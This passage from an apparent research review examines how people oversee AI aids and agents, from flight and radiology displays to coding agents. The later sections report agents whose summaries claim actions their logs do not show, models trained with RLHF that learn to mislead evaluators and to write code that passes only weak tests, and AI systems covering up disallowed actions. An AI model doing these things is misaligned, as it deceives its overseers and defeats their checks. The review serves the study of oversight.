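This contrasts with the Mars landings, where seeing the conditions probably did improve people's discernment. But Wright and colleagues warn that their two experiments are not directly comparable. The fuller map gave people one piece of information about the planned route and two about the detour, so they had more reasons to reject the detour. In the first experiment, the researchers told people that the detour was at least as safe as the planned route, so a needless detour may have seemed harmless. This may partly explain why people accepted wrong suggestions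 so often in that experiment.

Another problem is that Wright and colleagues count it as complacency whenever a person accepts a wrong suggestion, so someone who read everything and misjudged it would get the same score as someone who read nothing. In the first experiment, people took about as long to accept a wrong suggestion as to reject one, so they were not obviously rushing. The researchers tracked people's eye movements, but used the data to estimate mental workload, not to find out what people had read.

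### Do people look more carefully when they ask to see more?

If people ignore information they haven't asked for, a designer could let them ask for it. Tatasciore and colleagues expected this to help, because someone who chooses to see more must think it is worth reading. They used the vehicle task again, with the simpler display and the fuller one that shows how the aid calculated its advice. The aid was right 80% of the time. Students completed 50 missions with each display and another 50 in which they could choose between the two.

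In the first experiment, 73 students previewed each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty. They then were given or chose a display and had 24 seconds to decide. In the second, 88 students started with the simpler display and could click for the fuller one at any time within 30 seconds.

Participants asked for the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared immediately and asking carried no penalty. In the second experiment, 21 students never asked for it and 12 asked every time.

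Letting students choose their display did not help them catch more errors. The correct-rejection rate did not differ significantly between the simpler display, the fuller display and the free choice in either experiment. In the first experiment, it was highest with the simpler display (p = 0.09 for the overall difference). Students accepted slightly more good advice when they could choose than when they had only the simpler display (91% compared with 88% in the first experiment). They reported a higher workload when they could choose in the first experiment, but not in the second.

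Students mostly asked for more information when a mission looked hard. In the first experiment, they rated the difficulty of the missions on which they asked at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. But the aid can also be wrong on easy missions. Its errors came from leaving out a factor such as rain or miscalculating its effect, and students couldn't tell that this had happened until they looked at the information. They responded to their own need for help, although by the formula the value of a check also depends on the chance that the aid is wrong.

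They did not ask significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus (40% of missions versus 37%). This is surprising, because higher stakes made people check more in Loft and colleagues' earlier experiment.

The missions where students asked for the fuller display were harder than the rest, so Tatasciore and colleagues could not fairly compare the two. These results therefore don't show that the display was useless on those missions. In an earlier experiment they describe, people who could ask for extra information did so on 68% of trials. They were about as accurate as people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order, but they decided faster and reported more trust.

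Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled six vehicle experiments that compared the fuller and simpler displays, including these two. With the fuller display, people accepted more good advice, decided faster and reported a lower workload. They were also more inclined to agree with the advice, and they rejected no more wrong advice. The flat correct-rejection rate was therefore not unique to the 2024 experiment.

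### What happens when pilots can read the situation first?

The students saw the aid's advice whether or not they asked to see how the aid had calculated it. A designer can also delay the advice until people have studied the situation. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tried this with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot flew alone and had to choose an airport when the flight couldn't continue as planned.

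All the pilots had a table of nearby airports with details such as the weather, the runways and the fuel that would be left on arrival. Eight had only this table, which appeared when the emergency began. Another eight also got up to three recommended airports at that point. A third group of eight had what Zhang and colleagues call continuous support, which let them use the table throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems in yellow and red. This group got no recommendations. The last eight had continuous support and also got recommendations in the emergency.

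The system gave sensible recommendations in the first two scenarios, an engine failure and a passenger's heart attack. Nearly all the pilots in every group chose the airport it recommended, including those who never saw a recommendation, so no version of the system appeared to make them reject good advice.

In the third scenario, Hamburg airport closed during a flight there, and the system recommended Hanover. This looked reasonable, but other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover and fill it up. The system ignored traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what was in the table. They counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

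| What pilots had | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Table and recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous support and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The difference between the first two groups is statistically significant (p = 0.02). Both groups had the same facts on the screen and plenty of time, so the recommendations seem to have stopped experienced pilots from thinking of the traffic. Three pilots in the recommendations group ignored the recommendations at first and worked out their own options, and two of them did think of the traffic.

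It is less clear that continuous support protects against this. When pilots had recommendations, three of eight made the mistake with continuous support and six of eight without it, but chance could easily produce that difference in groups this small. Half of the pilots who had continuous support and no recommendations made the same mistake. The system had used red to highlight slightly wet runways at Berlin, which was a better choice. Several pilots said the wet runways didn't matter but the red was hard to ignore. Marking some facts as bad is already a judgment about the case, so a display that does this is no longer a pure world-state display.

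Pilots who had only the plain table chose Hanover least often, but in the engine failure they took about 99 seconds longer to decide than pilots with continuous support and 119 seconds longer than pilots with both kinds of help. In the heart attack, the most urgent scenario, pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone, although this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Many of the pilots with both kinds of help had already picked Casablanca during the flight in case something urgent happened, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw only the recommendation had to check it from scratch.

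Preparation helped less when it didn't fit the emergency. After the engine failed, pilots spent several minutes securing it, and by then the aircraft had moved. Before Hamburg closed, most pilots had been preparing to land quickly in an emergency, not to find a convenient airport near their destination.

The study is valuable because few experiments use experts and realistic tasks, but each pilot received only one bad recommendation, and it came after two good ones. In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said they most valued a quick overview of the information. Seventeen liked or wanted recommendations, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. One compared receiving a recommendation to hearing a captain name a favourite airport before asking the first officer, who will then probably just agree. Several suggested showing the recommendation only after the pilot has decided.

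### Should clinicians judge the image first?

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Some saw the AI's answers and confidence along with the image. Others gave a provisional diagnosis, which they could revise after seeing the AI's answers.

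Radiologists who judged first, before seeing the AI's advice, accepted fewer of its errors but also less of its good advice. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change in response bias than a gain in sensitivity. Judging first did not take longer overall, but these radiologists found the AI less useful.

Radiologists who made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer rarely changed it. Fogliato and colleagues had worried that people who saw the AI's answer at the start would anchor on it, but people can also anchor on their own answer. The radiologists who judged first were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This makes errors harder to catch, because a second opinion is most useful when a competent overseer and a good AI disagree.

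Although the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its advice from the start did only marginally better than the others, because they also accepted more of its mistakes. The timing of the advice made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings, so it might matter less for Adams, who is looking for a possible bleed, than these overall results suggest.

Nineteen people is a small sample to divide between two procedures. Fogliato and colleagues also chose X-rays on which experts tended to disagree, and treated a finding as present if at least half of an earlier panel had marked it. Some of what counted as AI errors may therefore have been defensible readings. A strength of the study is that the radiologists were experts doing a task close to their daily work, while most earlier studies of order tested lay people.

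Studies disagree about whether it helps people to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. According to Fogliato and colleagues, an experiment by Green and Chen found that requiring this improved predictions only slightly. An earlier experiment by Fogliato found no difference, and one by Bucinca and colleagues found that people who judged first relied less on wrong advice.

### Making people think before they accept

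Asking people for their own judgment first is one kind of cognitive forcing, Bucinca's term for designs that interrupt quick, automatic thinking as people make a decision. Other kinds make people wait for the AI's answer or show it only on request. Bucinca reports that cognitive forcing significantly reduces over-reliance. Fogliato and colleagues, summarizing the research, add that these designs improved performance but took more time, although judging first did not slow down the radiologists. Zhang and colleagues note that people tend to find these designs less pleasant to use.

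Tatasciore and colleagues always showed students the recommendation and let them request only the calculation behind it. Their study therefore didn't test giving advice only on request, and nothing made students think before they knew the aid's answer. The Mars experiments can't show whether thinking first helps, because everyone made a first decision before seeing the recommendation and the separate effect of the quizzes is unclear.

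As the aid improves, making people judge first takes more time for each extra error they catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judging first adds 30 seconds per scan and raises the share of wrong advice Adams rejects from 60% to 70%. With a tool that is wrong on 20% of scans, she catches one more error in every 50 scans, for 25 minutes of extra work. With a tool that is wrong on 5%, she needs 200 scans and 100 extra minutes to catch one more. That time may still be worth spending to catch a missed bleed, but not to correct a trivial finding.

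Zhang and colleagues also object that cognitive forcing leaves people without support while they form their own judgment. A world-state display could provide that support without revealing the AI's answer. Adams could study the unmarked images and the old scan and record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the tool's recommendation. Since the radiologists who judged first tended to keep their diagnosis and ask for fewer second opinions, her screen should also make it easy to call a colleague when she and the tool disagree.

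## What if the AI itself reports the situation?

In most experiments on displays, people could trust the facts on the screen because the researchers had put them there. In newer systems, an AI often prepares both the facts and the advice. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) tested what people do when the AI gets those facts wrong. Its 80 online participants decided where to put food and a generator in a storm-struck city, with help from two AI agents.

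Each city was a grid of 64 squares, and participants chose a block of four squares for each resource. They could see where people lived and where the power was out. They also needed to know which areas were flooded or off limits, but they never saw the original maps of these. Each agent condensed those two maps into one. One agent then suggested where to put the food, and the other suggested where to put the generator. Participants could override both suggestions, and after each of the 12 tasks they learned how good their choices were.

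For half of the participants, the agents' combined maps could conflict. In six tasks, one agent showed a wrong map and the other a right one, so participants could see the right map but had to judge which one it was. For the other half, both agents always showed the same combined map, and in six tasks it was wrong. In each half, 20 of the 40 participants read a briefing on the agents' tendency to make errors and on how differences between the agents affected the maps.

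| Effect of the briefing on | When the maps could conflict | When the maps always matched |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of decisions | Lower (p < 0.01) | No detectable difference (p = 0.84) |
| How often people opened a map | Less often (p < 0.01) | Less often (p < 0.001) |
| Time per decision | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) |
| Agreement with the agents | Higher (p < 0.05) | Higher (p < 0.001) |

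When the maps could conflict, people without the briefing checked more, took longer and made better decisions on average. Narayanan and Feigh think the unexplained conflict made these people vigilant, while the briefing gave the others an "illusion of understanding". Briefed people improved faster over the 12 tasks, by about 1.0 point per task on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.6 for the others. But the difference between these rates is smaller than its uncertainty, so it is weak evidence that briefed people would have caught up.

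Narayanan and Feigh also conclude that the briefing made people accept more suggestions without making them over-reliant, because it did not change how often they agreed or disagreed appropriately. This reading is generous. The agents were right only half the time, so accepting more of their suggestions was not a benefit in itself, and briefed people made worse decisions when the maps could conflict.

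When the maps always matched, people without the briefing again checked far more and took longer, but the extra checking didn't help them because both agents showed the same wrong map.

A visible conflict between two AI-made maps is therefore a useful warning, and merging them into one map would remove it. Matching maps are reassuring only if one agent can be wrong when the other is right. The researchers scripted the errors in this experiment, so it can't show how often two real agents would disagree when one is wrong.

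### What an agent's report leaves out

Language-model agents carry out tasks on a computer or write code with little supervision. Someone who has asked one to fix a bug can read its closing summary, the log of its actions, or the resulting code. The summary is the agent's own account, so a log that the surrounding software records automatically is more trustworthy, but the log may not show whether an action had the intended effect. The world state here is the code and what happens when it runs.

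Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared summaries with logs from 5,851 real sessions between developers and coding agents. A typical session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims, and the average summary covered about one action in eleven. Many of the omissions may not matter, since readers don't need a list of every file the agent opened. Claims with no matching action in the log matter more. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only searches through the test files and no test run. Another reported sending its changes to a shared repository, but its log contained no command to do so.

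The researchers checked 99 claims against the logs by hand and found no supporting action for 63 of them. They sampled only from claims that simple text matching couldn't settle, so this is not an overall error rate. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from the same family as most of the agents, had judged the same claims and accepted 37 of the 63. At least with this model, a second AI checking the first one's report would therefore have passed more than half of these unsupported claims.

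An incomplete summary was a weak warning sign, since summaries covered only about 1.6 percentage points fewer actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions. A developer who compared the summary with the plan might therefore be reassured by the match when the agent had done something else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not test readers, so they can't show how often such summaries mislead people.

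*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) tested whether reviewers could spot decisions that came up in a conversation but were missing from the resulting design document. They found 62% of these omissions with the document alone and 95% when they also had the transcript. The transcript made almost no difference to finding faults that were visible in the document. The reviewers appear to have been AI models, which can read a long transcript in full every time, so a busy person would probably gain less from the transcript.

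Omissions are hard to spot because nothing in the remaining text looks wrong. Suppose a language model summarizes the record of Adams's patient, the man with the suspected bleed, on one page and leaves out the scan from two years ago. Nothing on that page conflicts with the CT tool's recommendation, and Adams has no reason to suspect that an older scan exists.

A small study in *CARE* (2026) tested software that flags possible omissions in AI-written medical summaries. Three clinicians reviewed 25 documents each, with the original record in front of them. With the software, the share of omissions they found themselves rose by 9.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. They left 44% of the summaries' invented sentences unchanged. The study's main measure counts an omission as covered if either the clinician or the software pointed it out, so a good score doesn't mean the clinician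 acted on the omission. In an automated check of the edited summaries, editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without the software.

### Do people catch an agent's mistakes?

Few user studies of language-model agents report both how many errors people caught and how much correct work they rejected. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with three studies of 12 technology workers each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows a running account of its steps next to screenshots.

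In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and checked the results. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order, read in the log that three items were in the cart, and believed it, although the browser showed only two. Another task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed.

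The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The full log was always available too.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 s |
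| Paragraph with links | 52% | 83% | 294 s |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 542 s |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain these differences. For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct judgment. The reasons people gave are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong number off a page, and a flowchart of its steps would not show that mistake.

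For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the relevant steps and screenshots and compared this display with the ordinary log. Twelve new participants each judged two right and two wrong answers with each display. The counts in the table were calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
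| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people accepted two more right answers. They caught the same number of errors, somewhat faster, and were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. With only 24 wrong answers per display, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Participants could also do the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced any difference between the displays.

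The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand to match the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. People then saw the agent's mistake repeated in a form that looked like verification.

Overseers can also watch an agent while it works, but it can be hard to follow. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people oversaw agents on websites with manipulative designs, with the agent's written plan on one side of the screen and its live actions on the other. Eight participants described switching back and forth, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skipped or gave up on an agent's displayed reasoning because it took too much time or attention.

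*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 people on live websites. The strategy more reliably affected how often people faced a problematic action than whether they corrected it once it was visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's ability to stop the remaining ones did not improve as much. This resembles the StarCraft study, in which players learned to keep the AI out of situations where it failed. Preventing an agent's errors may be easier than catching them, but the two need separate measures.

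### When people can inspect the result

People still miss many errors when they can see everything the agent produced. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. They had the full requirements and the code, and could run the code on any input. The code also had to pass automatic checks, but participants were warned that these covered only basic functions.

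In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. In one, the program was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the provided example might not reveal this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance.

People resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the automatic tests, but in 23 cases this was generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own work. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases and failed to recognise what it meant in five of those, so the difficulty in this study was mostly knowing what to test.

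People's confidence was a poor guide to whether the code still had a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code, so the difference overstates how much longer they looked for errors.

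Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although each of those groups had only six or seven people. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They did about as much extra checking as before, but that checking led them to the defect more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement. The defects also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

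Everyone in this study saw the same screen, so it does not compare showing the code with showing a summary or a log. Dissanayake and colleagues also don't report how often people broke correct code while looking for faults, which is equivalent to rejecting good advice. Still, the study shows that an accurate view of the result is not enough for people who don't know which part of it to test. A display could help by listing the requirements that the automatic checks don't test, which is one of the designs the researchers suggest.

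### Judging an answer without the source text

An overseer who can't open the files or web pages has to judge the AI's account without checking it against them. Several experiments have tested an extreme version of this, in which people judge answers to questions about a story they have not read. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people in this position written arguments for a right answer and a wrong one. The arguments did not make them more accurate, but short extracts from the story did.

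Longer exchanges have worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had two people who knew a story argue for opposite answers to a question about it, in front of a judge who did not know the story. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they had a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

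The debaters in both experiments could quote the story, so the judges saw parts of it. A debater has a reason to quote whatever the opponent left out, while a single AI writing a summary has no such reason. This may be why debate did better here than in Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, where one model wrote the arguments for both sides. Debate is a weaker safeguard when neither side has the fact that matters, as when both of Narayanan and Feigh's agents showed the same wrong map.

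### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

The source text is also of limited use to people who don't have time to read it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave 35 people a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a language model's answer with an argument for it. The evaluators had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read.

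Wen and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of training, affects people's ability to judge such answers. In RLHF, a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, though a second model usually does the rating in place of people. They trained one model on ratings specific to this task and another on general ratings from a public website where users compare chatbots.

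| Training signal | Wrong answers rejected before training | Wrong answers rejected after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings for this task | 59% | 35% |
| General chatbot ratings | 53% | 30% |

The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made their wrong answers much more convincing. Someone deciding by coin toss would have rejected 50% of the wrong answers. Although nobody had instructed the models to mislead people, they had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence and to give consistent but untrue arguments.

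A second experiment used programming problems. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically written two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the tests people wrote. The share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose by 18 percentage points, even though the students could observe each program's behaviour directly.

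The models were small and are now old, and the time limits were tight. People with an hour for each passage would surely have caught more. But the work identified a risk that most display experiments leave out. An AI trained on people's approval may come to make errors that its overseer tends to miss, including errors that are missed because the overseer trusts a particular display. In the vehicle and Mars tasks, the researchers chose the errors in advance, so the errors didn't become harder to see in response to what people checked.

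The concern has since shifted from persuasive answers to what agents do and report. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, writes that Claude and other AI systems have attempted to cover up disallowed actions. When an agent hides an action, the overseer can't rely on its summary for the information they most need, so an independently recorded log becomes more valuable.

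### What can a model's internal activity show?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer or an automatic monitor can read it. Lindsey expects this written reasoning to become less informative, because more capable models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

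Researchers are therefore trying to read a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it works. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate these numbers into readable text, using a method called natural language autoencoders. Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity.

Even a perfect reading of a model's internal activity would differ from a world-state display, because it would show the model's representation of the situation, which can be wrong. It would be most useful when an agent's report differs from its internal representation. If a coding agent reports that all tests passed but its internal activity indicates that it never ran them, a monitor might expose the false report. But if the agent has misunderstood how refunds work, its internal activity and its report would both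 indicate that the program is correct. To find that error, someone would still have to enter a charge and an equal refund and check the balance.
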